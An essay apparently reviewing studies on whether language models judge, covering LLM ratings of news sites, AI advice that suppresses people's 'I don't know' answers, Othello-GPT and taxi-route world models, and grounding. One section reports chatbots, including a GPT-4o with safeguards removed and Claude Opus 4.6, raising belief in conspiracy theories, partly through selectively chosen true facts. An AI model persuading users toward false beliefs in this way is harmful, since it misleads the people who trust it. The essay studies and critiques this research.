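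Each model received the text of a site's homepage and had to classify the site as reliable or unreliable, place it on a political scale from left to right, and list keywords explaining its rating. The prompt did not define reliability. The six models were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since outperformed all six.

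The models were good at spotting unreliable sites, agreeing with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of them. Some did worse on reliable sites, with Llama 4 Maverick calling 35% of them unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%. Loru and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts on 916 sites with those of a second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check. Agreement was often above 90% for sites the service rates as high or low credibility. The models disagreed with each other about sites it rates in the middle, and the same two models called about three quarters of these unreliable. It is hard to say which answer was right for these sites, since the models had only two labels to choose from.

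Error rates also varied with outlets' political leaning. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of political orientation and reliability rating and counted the mistakes. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Vocabulary may be the reason. When the models listed words from a homepage that had led them to call it unreliable, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" came up often. Loru and colleagues think it more likely that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text than that the models have partisan preferences. The models would then also reject legitimate conservative journalism that shares some of the vocabulary.

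This is probably the study's best evidence for the claim about models, because the mistake is in the direction we would expect from word association. A rater who looked only at corrections and ownership would have less reason to make it. But such prejudice is common among people too, and we do not usually conclude that a person who gives a prejudiced verdict has made no judgement.

### Ratings from the web address alone

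Loru and colleagues then withheld the homepage and gave the models only the site's web address. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the sites a model puts in a class that belong there. Recall, R, is the share of the sites in that class that the model identifies. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), with a maximum of 1. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, a little below the simple average of 0.75, because F1 is lower than the average when precision and recall differ.

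Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. These scores look high partly because the task has only two possible answers. A program that called every site reliable would have a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.68 on the reliable class. If that is the right baseline, Gemini gained about 0.10 from the address and another 0.08 from the page. If the published scores average the two classes, the baseline is much lower and the address accounts for more of the success. Either way, the page added very little for GPT.

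The models must therefore have had information about many of these outlets before the test. Loru and colleagues conclude that prior information about an outlet may shape the ratings more than the content of its page. That seems right, so agreement with NewsGuard cannot show that a model assessed the page it was given. A homepage normally carries the outlet's name, so even the higher scores may depend heavily on reputation.

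A model that relies on an outlet's reputation may still be judging the outlet. People asked whether the *Financial Times* is reliable usually answer without opening a copy, and their answer may still rest on good evidence that others gathered. Cases in which reputation and content conflict are more interesting. Researchers could put the text of a hoax site under a respected newspaper's address, or invent an outlet that appears in no model's training data, and check whether the rating follows reputation or content. The main text of the study reports no test of this kind.

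The keywords cannot fill the gap, because the models produced them in the same answer as the verdict. The experiments by Yu and colleagues showed that the reasoning a model writes may have had little influence on its answer. Loru and colleagues themselves call the keywords indirect evidence.

### Fifty people and a team of Gemini agents

Loru and colleagues compared models with people more directly by having both follow the same procedure. They recruited 50 Italian-speaking adults with no training in assessing sources. Each participant chose and ranked the five criteria that seemed most relevant from a list of six: factual accuracy, ownership transparency, author accountability, diversity of perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing. Participants then browsed six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, scored each site from 1 to 5 on their chosen criteria,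 and answered yes or no to "Is this website reliable?" The session took 15 to 20 minutes, which left about three minutes per site.

To produce the model's ratings, the researchers built a chain of agents that all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent picked and ranked the criteria, and two others downloaded the homepage and up to two articles. Five more each scored the site on one criterion and explained the score, and a final agent turned their reports into a verdict. Some sites blocked automated downloads, so the comparison covers 27 of the 37 outlets that people rated.

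The agents flagged every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable but were less accurate on the reliable ones. People were about as likely to trust a site that NewsGuard rates unreliable as one it rates reliable. The agents flagged 77% of the outlets that people rated reliable and most of those that people distrusted, so they must have flagged most of the outlets they saw. A rater that flags most outlets will catch nearly all the unreliable ones whether or not it reads them carefully.

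The rankings are harder to reconcile with the idea that people judge and models approximate. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents also consistently placed ownership transparency in the top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last when they did. Professional fact-checkers care a good deal about who owns and funds a site. The participants gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, and Loru and colleagues connect this preference with a known tendency to find fluent statements more believable. The people in this experiment therefore appear more prone than the agents to substitute surface features for checking.

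Loru and colleagues nonetheless say that people's choice to put accuracy first "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", while they attribute the same choice by the model to lexical associations and patterns learned in training. The experiment did not record how people or the model arrived at this choice, so the difference in explanation comes from what the researchers already believed about them. They may be right, but the experiment does not test their view.

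Two features of the design also limit what the rankings can show. Participants and agents chose their criteria before they read any of the pages, and a rater can say that ownership matters without ever looking for the owner. The study compared 50 individuals with repeated runs of one system, so one would expect people's rankings to vary more than the model's, as they did.

A fairer test would change the pages. If researchers removed the notice saying who owns a site, a rater's score should fall only if the rater had used that information rather than just mentioned it. Researchers could run the same test on people and on agents without assuming that either group deliberates. It would show which information affected a verdict, though not how.

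### Later descriptions of the study

Some later descriptions go beyond what Loru and colleagues reported. The most important case is a February 2026 essay by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. It cites the study for the claim that people "frequently downgraded confidence or withheld firm judgments" when evidence about a source was mixed or incomplete, and that models gave confident verdicts in the same cases, even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

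The main text describes nothing that could have measured this, though such a finding would be direct evidence for the metacognitive fault line, the alleged difference in noticing uncertainty and holding back. Participants had to answer yes or no about each site and were not asked how confident they were. The models had to choose between two labels, so the task gave them no way to abstain. Participants could have expressed doubt by giving middling scores on the five-point scales, but the main text does not analyse the scores for this. Nor does it describe any condition in which the researchers flagged uncertainty to the models. It refers readers to the appendix for prompts, further results, checks at other temperature settings and people's ratings of all 37 outlets, but does not mention a measure of confidence or abstention there.

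According to Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article, the 50 people and all six models rated sources and justified their ratings. The published study compared only one model with those 50 people, and its methods describe no written justifications from the participants. The second difference matters because the article contrasts models' justifications with people's, which it describes as drawing on facts, past events and experience. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, a press release from the researchers' university, Sapienza, describes both models and people judging hundreds of sites. NewsGuard's reviewers rated that many, but each participant in the laboratory judged six.

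People may well withhold judgment more readily than models when they have little evidence, but the news study could not test this because no one in it had that option.

### Wrong advice about films

In the second paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants recruited online. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so that a model trained largely on text would tend to invent them. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which did invent them.

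In the first experiment (1a), some participants could ask the live model each question before answering, and the rest had no AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the second experiment (1b) anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers that Step 3.5 Flash had given earlier. The remaining experiments used the same recorded answers. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants were also offered 10 cents for each right answer, with a loss of 10 cents for each wrong one and no gain or loss for declining to answer. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do above search results.

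The table gives the average share of the six questions on which participants withheld an answer or gave a correct one.

| Experiment | Payment | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | ±10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
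| 3 | ±10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | ±10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect is large in every row. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, comparing the groups also shows where the extra mistakes came from. In experiment 3 without payment, people with no AI withheld about 32 answers in every 100, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. People with AI withheld 2, got about 11 right and got 88 wrong. The advice led to roughly 47 additional errors, of which 30 correspond to questions that people would otherwise have left unanswered and 17 to questions they would otherwise have got right.

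The unpaid groups with AI scored about what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a white uniform and a green turtle, match ones that the researchers accepted, so copying every suggestion would have produced an average score of about 11%. The groups scored 10%, 11% and 7%. When advice was optional, the unpaid participants asked for it on more than five of the six questions.

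Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people with no AI and 75.9 for people who could ask it for advice. With payment, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. Marcoccia and colleagues write in their summary that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the paid groups. In the unpaid groups, people who could ask for advice were more than two and a half times as confident as people with no AI, but gave the right answer about a third as often.

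Payment made people more careful but did not undo the effect. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, requests for advice fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, withholding with AI rose from 2% to 8%, and accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that payment would increase withholding, but by less when people had access to AI. None of the three experiments supported this. Where payment increased withholding, it did so by similar amounts with and without AI.

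Even so, the paid participants in experiment 3 who had AI did badly. Based on the averages in the table, a participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without AI. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the participant is more than 50% likely to be right.

The measure of suspending judgement is a little rough, because the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as well as "I don't know". A participant who wanted to avoid thinking might leave a question blank when no help was available but copy a suggestion when it was. Some of the difference may therefore reflect two ways of avoiding effort in a short survey that paid 30 pence. People's readiness to withhold an answer also depended on the format. In experiment 2, where the researchers asked for a confidence rating after each question, the rate of withholding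 in the unpaid group without AI was only 17%, compared with 32 to 44% in the other experiments.

The scoring may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. One question asks what vehicle a character called Monica drives. The correct answer is a blue Toyota, but the researchers also accepted "a car", so a vague guess could count as right while a participant who trusted the AI and wrote "Fiat 500" was marked wrong. This problem affects one question in six and does not affect the results on withholding.

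### Whether following the advice was a mistake

Reliance on AI is hard to study because following advice is often sensible. If a model is usually right, someone who stops saying "I don't know" after consulting it has simply learned something. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore made the advice wrong, and they argue that the resulting drop in "I don't know" answers "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

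This conclusion is too strong, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what the person delegating could know. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and the paper describes no feedback on earlier answers that might have warned them. The recorded answers contradicted one another, naming a boar, a crocodile and a wolf as the figurehead of the pirate ship in the Asterix stories, but someone who asked for advice saw only one answer. If the researchers had given people a film encyclopedia with six false entries, most would probably have copied those too, and we would hardly accuse them of abandoning their judgement.

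Some evidence suggests that people were nevertheless too trusting. Paid participants got more answers right than unpaid ones, although the advice was the same, so some unpaid participants who followed it could have done better by relying on themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues also point to earlier research on advice in general, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. The comparison is imperfect, since many participants here may have had no opinion about a turtle's colour beforehand. More generally, Ashbach (2025), in *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability*, reports that people misjudge how reliable AI language tools are.

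The experiments cannot show how much harm this readiness to follow advice does in everyday use, because that depends on how often the advice is right. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to newer models in July 2026, and the answers they reprint from ChatGPT-5.5 are acceptable on five of them. A participant who copied all six would have scored 83% and earned 40 cents. People scored about 28% unaided, so whether following a model's advice looks reckless or prudent depends on how the model's accuracy compares with that baseline.

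Better advice would not remove the problem altogether. Even someone copying ChatGPT-5.5 should have withheld an answer about Monica's car, because the model said she rode a scooter. Spotting one bad answer among six is a different task from rejecting advice that is nearly always bad, and it is closer to what most users face. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested what happens when the AI is usually correct. They also used only one kind of question and small sums of money, and they did not record whether participants looked elsewhere for the answer.

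One older experiment suggests that accurate advice does not necessarily help. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but showing people its verdicts did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. So people do not follow AI in every setting, and they may be more willing to defer to it on film trivia than on political claims they already have views on.

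### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

The advice in the film experiments was a few sentences long and included no reasons to believe it. A conversation gives people more chance to question what they are told. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between chatbots and 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The researchers' automated check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

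In the first experiment, researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1. The standard GPT-4o had nearly the same effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. For both versions, the difference between the size of the increase and the decrease was not statistically significant, so arguing against the theory, which was usually the correct side, had no clear advantage. People also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as the better source of new information and thought its arguments were stronger.

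This fits the claim about people quite well, but it does not mean that they respond to fluency alone. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Truth had a clearer advantage when people decided what to tell others. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour had a much smaller effect or none, even with models that had greatly changed people's private beliefs. Perhaps people apply a higher standard when their reputation is at stake.

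The false beliefs were also easy to correct, at least straight away. After the first experiment, the researchers told the participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the correction also came from a chatbot, so the drop may partly reflect the same willingness to accept what a chatbot says.

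Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a conspiracy by 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 16, even though a smaller share of Claude's checked claims supporting the conspiracy were false (41%, compared with 89% for Gemini). In the earlier experiments, belief rose even after the conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a reader who checked every sentence might still reach the wrong conclusion.

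In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues again used standard GPT-4o but instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that a fact-checking model with web access rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Conversations promoting the theories raised belief by about 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so, and it often argued against the theory instead.

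This is hard to reconcile with the statement that nothing inside a language model separates true continuations from false ones. If nothing did, an instruction to be truthful could not reduce the falsehoods. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors could reply that the instruction makes the model imitate careful writing, which contains fewer errors. That may be so, and the experiment doesn't show that the model weighs evidence. But imitating careful writing would not cut false claims by about three quarters unless the model had learned a good deal about which claims careful writers make.

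### Recorded answers and the question about models

In four of the five film experiments, no language model was running, and people read sentences that the researchers had saved from the first experiment. Whatever made people stop saying "I don't know" must lie in the sentences, the fact that they came from an AI, and what people expected of an AI. Settling whether Step 3.5 Flash forms beliefs or is only Blockhead with a larger store of replies would not change the figures in the table.

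The effect on people could therefore be real whether or not models are epistemic agents, so it is not evidence on that question. A confident but misinformed friend can also talk someone out of admitting ignorance, and we do not infer that the friend has no beliefs. Epistemia requires both an unevaluated answer and a reader who accepts it, and the film experiments provide evidence only of acceptance.

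Marcoccia and colleagues do suggest a connection, writing that a language model must always produce an output and that users who delegate to it "may inherit its lack of suspension". Whether models really lack the ability to suspend judgment is a separate question, but the same film questions could test whether users inherit this lack. If some of the recorded answers said "I don't know", people who adopt a model's habits should start withholding again on those questions, while people who merely like having an answer might still guess. The researchers could also attribute identical sentences to a search engine, an encyclopedia or a film student. If withholding fell just as far with every label, the cause would be the availability of an answer and would have little to do with AI.

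## An Othello board and a New York street map inside neural networks

The film experiments could not show what a language model computes. On the rival view, a model's computation includes usable representations of the world. Testing that means looking inside a network, preferably one whose world is small enough to check completely. Supporters of this view most often cite evidence from the board game Othello, and some of the best evidence against it comes from taxi routes in Manhattan.

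### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour, so anyone who wants to know which moves are legal has to work out the colours on the board.

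Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The weights began at random, and the training data contained no rules, no picture of a board and nothing stating that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games and another from 20 million synthetic games of randomly chosen legal moves.

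On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games that were not in its training data, which it could not have memorised.

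### Reading the board and then changing it

The researchers next trained 64 probes, one per square, to tell from the network's activity whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Slightly more complex probes reduced the error to 1.7%. On an untrained network, which also preserves some information about the moves, the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26%. This suggests that the more complex probes weren't just working out the board by themselves from that information.

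Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a better answer to this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, and a black disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next.

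Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Suppose a network's activity has two parts, one containing a map of the board and the other containing everything the later layers use. A probe would succeed on the first part, even though the map had no effect on any move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses this example to explain why researchers also need interventions.

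In the Othello intervention, the researchers paused the network partway through a calculation and adjusted its activity until the probe's output for one square switched to the opposite colour. They then let the calculation continue, repeating the adjustment in later layers because the network otherwise tended to restore the original board. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N highest-ranked moves. They counted one error for each legal move missing from the network's list and one for each illegal move on it.

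Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Each wrong move also displaces a right one, so a mistake counts as at least two errors, and at most about six cases in 100 contained one. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler change, x′ = x + αd, where x is the network's activity, d is the direction their probe had found for "mine" or "yours", and α sets the size of the change. Their average was 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change.

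Some of the altered boards could not occur in any legal game, and on these the average was only 0.06 errors. This is hard to explain if the network is a version of Blockhead, the imaginary machine with a stored reply for every input, because no list of moves leads to such a board, so it could have no stored reply. The result is good evidence that this small network has an internal representation in the full sense, one that later computation uses.

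Late in the game, the network apparently uses both its internal board and simpler shortcuts to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Fewer squares are empty by then, so a simple rule may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the opponent's discs. However, changing the internal board still changed the network's predictions at this stage. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to find legal moves, which fits the first half of a game better than the second.

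*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven other language models on the same data. After training on all the synthetic games, each model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2%, far above the roughly 0.2% expected if errors on the two moves were independent. Accuracy on single moves is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a model represents the board reliably.

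### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks around the city.

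All three networks appeared to perform very well. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and 96 to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time between places that had not been paired in its training data.

But a program can score well on legal next moves without any map. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

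They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. If the routes end at different places, some list of directions should work from one and not from the other. The last two columns of the table give the networks' scores on these tests.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Same place treated alike | Real differences detected |
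|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The probe could usually identify the taxi's location, but two of the networks nearly always treated the same place differently when the taxi had reached it by a different route. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network has a usable map, a problem the Othello interventions were meant to address.

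Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a direction matched no real street. Even the network trained on random walks produced a map with streets labelled "northwest" that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they drew another map from true directions corrupted at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional errors by a system with the right map.

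In the last test, the researchers added detours. At each step, with a given probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one. They did the same with the two versions of Othello-GPT. The table shows the share of complete routes or games that remained valid.

| Network | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
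| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The training routes in the first row averaged roughly 40 directions. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about two thirds of such routes would contain no detour, which is close to the 69% that stayed valid. A single detour therefore seems to have usually been enough to make the rest of a route invalid. The network trained on random walks handled detours well even though its map also contained many impossible streets, so an incoherent map can evidently be good enough for a lot of navigation.

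### World models and local rules

The two studies are compatible. Nanda and colleagues intervened on the Othello network trained on synthetic games, and that network also passes the tests on which the taxi networks did badly. When different move sequences led to the same position, it treated them alike 98% of the time, and it detected essentially all real differences between positions. The Othello network trained on championship games scored 0% and 27% on the same two tests.

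van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. Random games reach all corners of what Othello allows, while experts' games, like sensible taxi routes, keep to a small part of it. This is plausible, but the comparison is not clean, because there were also far more synthetic games than championship ones. The taxi networks help a little here. The one trained on routes with simulated traffic had ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and many more weights, but was no more coherent. Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Even so, the random walks provided plenty of both and still left half of the same-place tests unsolved.

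The training task may matter too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) repeated the Manhattan tests with networks that learned to predict several steps at once. These networks became better at treating the same place consistently and slightly worse at telling different places apart, though a further change to the training largely reversed that decline.

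A local rule covers one kind of situation, and two local rules can give conflicting predictions with nothing in the system to resolve the conflict. In a coherent world model, all predictions depend on one representation of the present state, so the history that led to the state makes no difference, and a change to the representation changes every prediction that depends on it. A network can be partly a world model and partly a collection of local rules. Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give reliable predictions.

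Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a weaker definition that such a mixture could meet. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data the network receives about it, and f₁ the computation up to some layer. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g such that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In Othello, φ(w) lists the contents of the 64 squares and g is the probe. To exclude trivial cases, they call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute φ(w) directly from the input, and "causal" only if it affects the output.

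The disc colours meet both conditions in Othello-GPT. Whether a square is occupied does not count as learned, since anyone can read it from the list of moves.

The difference in definitions matters because each includes cases that the other excludes. A complete lookup table for noughts and crosses would pass tests like those in the taxi study, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say that it contained a model of the game. A network with a usable but patchy representation of the board would meet their definition but fail the taxi tests. Neither definition requires planning, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out possible games before choosing a move. Its training did little to encourage this, because it rewarded legal moves rather than winning ones.

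### Place, time and truth in models trained on ordinary text

These networks each learned one narrow kind of sequence, whereas a language model learns from text about almost everything. If a model's knowledge depends on how well its training data covers a subject, a language model's knowledge should be uneven, because people write about what seems worth mentioning and rarely state obvious facts, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

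Some of the knowledge does take the form of maps. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the probes could read the coordinates of cities and landmarks and the dates of historical figures and events. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which extends research on world models to poker, calls these maps approximately metric, meaning distances inside the model roughly match real ones. Supporters of the rival view rely heavily on this result. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites it as the Othello result appearing in a larger model, and concludes that language models' representations are far richer than their training task requires.

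Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are more cautious. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world, presumably because the names of neighbouring cities turn up in similar contexts. A probe might therefore find a map that was already in the text, and more work would be needed to show that the model had learned one. But if word statistics contain geography, calling a model "statistical" does not show that it lacks information about places. It matters more whether the model uses the map. If researchers moved the represented position of a city and the model's answers about distances and journey times all changed to match, that would resemble the Othello intervention.

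Researchers have had more trouble finding representations of truth than of place. Several groups have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, hoping to tell from a model's activity whether it treats a claim as true. Millière and Buckner describe tests by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which such probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. A probe that detects truth should give opposite results for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". These probes may have detected something closer to "a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

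This failure shows that those probes did not find a general representation of truth, but a model might still contain a more complicated one. Herrmann and Levinstein would call an internal state belief-like only if it usually matches the facts, is logically consistent, works the same way across subjects, and guides what the model writes. Even a state that met all four conditions might not be a belief.

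Researchers have causal evidence for some other representations. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, summarised by van Duijn and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that the model represented candidate rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the whole second line changed. So a system that writes one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead, which an account based on the latest token alone would not predict.

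On the other side, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may well do better, but other studies point the same way. One found that language models do arithmetic with many narrow numerical rules, and another found that networks could predict planetary orbits accurately without recovering a general law of gravity.

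### Gary Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote the February 2026 essay on artificial general intelligence with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that language models lack stable models of the world. His evidence is mostly behavioural. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he points to systems that fail at arithmetic and cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules are short and the position is always fully known, so a system that kept a reliable record of the position should not get lost.

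The argument has some force, because a model that breaks rules it can state has a problem other than not knowing them. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Murphy, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise reports that language models often make illegal moves when asked to play board and card games directly, and attributes this to fragile pattern-matching.

Still, the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model represents the puzzle. Eight discs require at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. A player who made each move correctly 99% of the time would finish without an error in only about 8% of attempts, and at 99.9% accuracy in about 77%. A model could therefore fail because it has a good representation but occasionally slips, or because it has no stable representation. The taxi study separated these explanations by adding slips to the true map and comparing the results, and a similar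 control would make Marcus's examples more informative. His article also discusses models such as OpenAI's o3, which newer models have surpassed.

The Othello interventions count against the strongest version of his view, that networks trained to predict sequences cannot form world models at all. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that language models trained on ordinary text have unstable world models, which is roughly what the rest of the evidence suggests.

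### The octopus and the grounding fault

If a network does contain a coherent map, what makes it a map of Manhattan and not just a pattern that happens to have the same shape? This question raises the grounding fault that Quattrociocchi and colleagues list. Grounding is the connection between a word or internal state and the thing it is about, and in their account a language model has only text to start from.

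Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the argument in 2020, in a thought experiment that van Duijn and colleagues retell. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it has nothing useful to say because it has no experience of anything the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone, however large it becomes.

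The bear makes the story persuasive, but it mixes two problems. The octopus has never encountered a bear, and it may also never have seen a message about one. Current language models have read many descriptions of bears, sticks and escapes, and can give sensible advice on all three. Bender and Koller can consistently reply that good advice would not show that the octopus understood it. But their argument then rests on the premise that meaning requires a connection to the world that text cannot supply, and no longer on a failure we could observe.

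Much like the octopus, Othello-GPT received only strings of symbols, yet it recovered the structure of the board. Models trained on ordinary text recover some structure too. According to van Duijn and colleagues, one study found that text-only models arrange colour words much as people perceive colours. In another, GPT-3 received a few examples of direction words in a small grid and correctly applied other direction words, even after the researchers rotated the grid. It failed when they scrambled the directions, as one would expect if it relied on how the words relate to each other.

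Yuan and Søgaard regard their Othello results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. They found that the internal states of their different networks matched closely, even when no paired examples guided the matching. But all those networks had learned from lists of moves, which would also describe a game played with coins on a tiled floor, so a sceptic can accept the match and still ask what connects any of the networks to an actual board.

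Causal history is one way to supply the connection. People can talk about the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having encountered either, because they learned the names from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who had. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in this way, since they learn from the writing of the same community. According to Millière and Buckner, the main objection is that a speaker may also have to intend to use a name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers reply that a model's design serves the same purpose as this intention, because training makes the model continue existing usage. Others drop the requirement for intention, noting that people can pass a name on without thinking about it.

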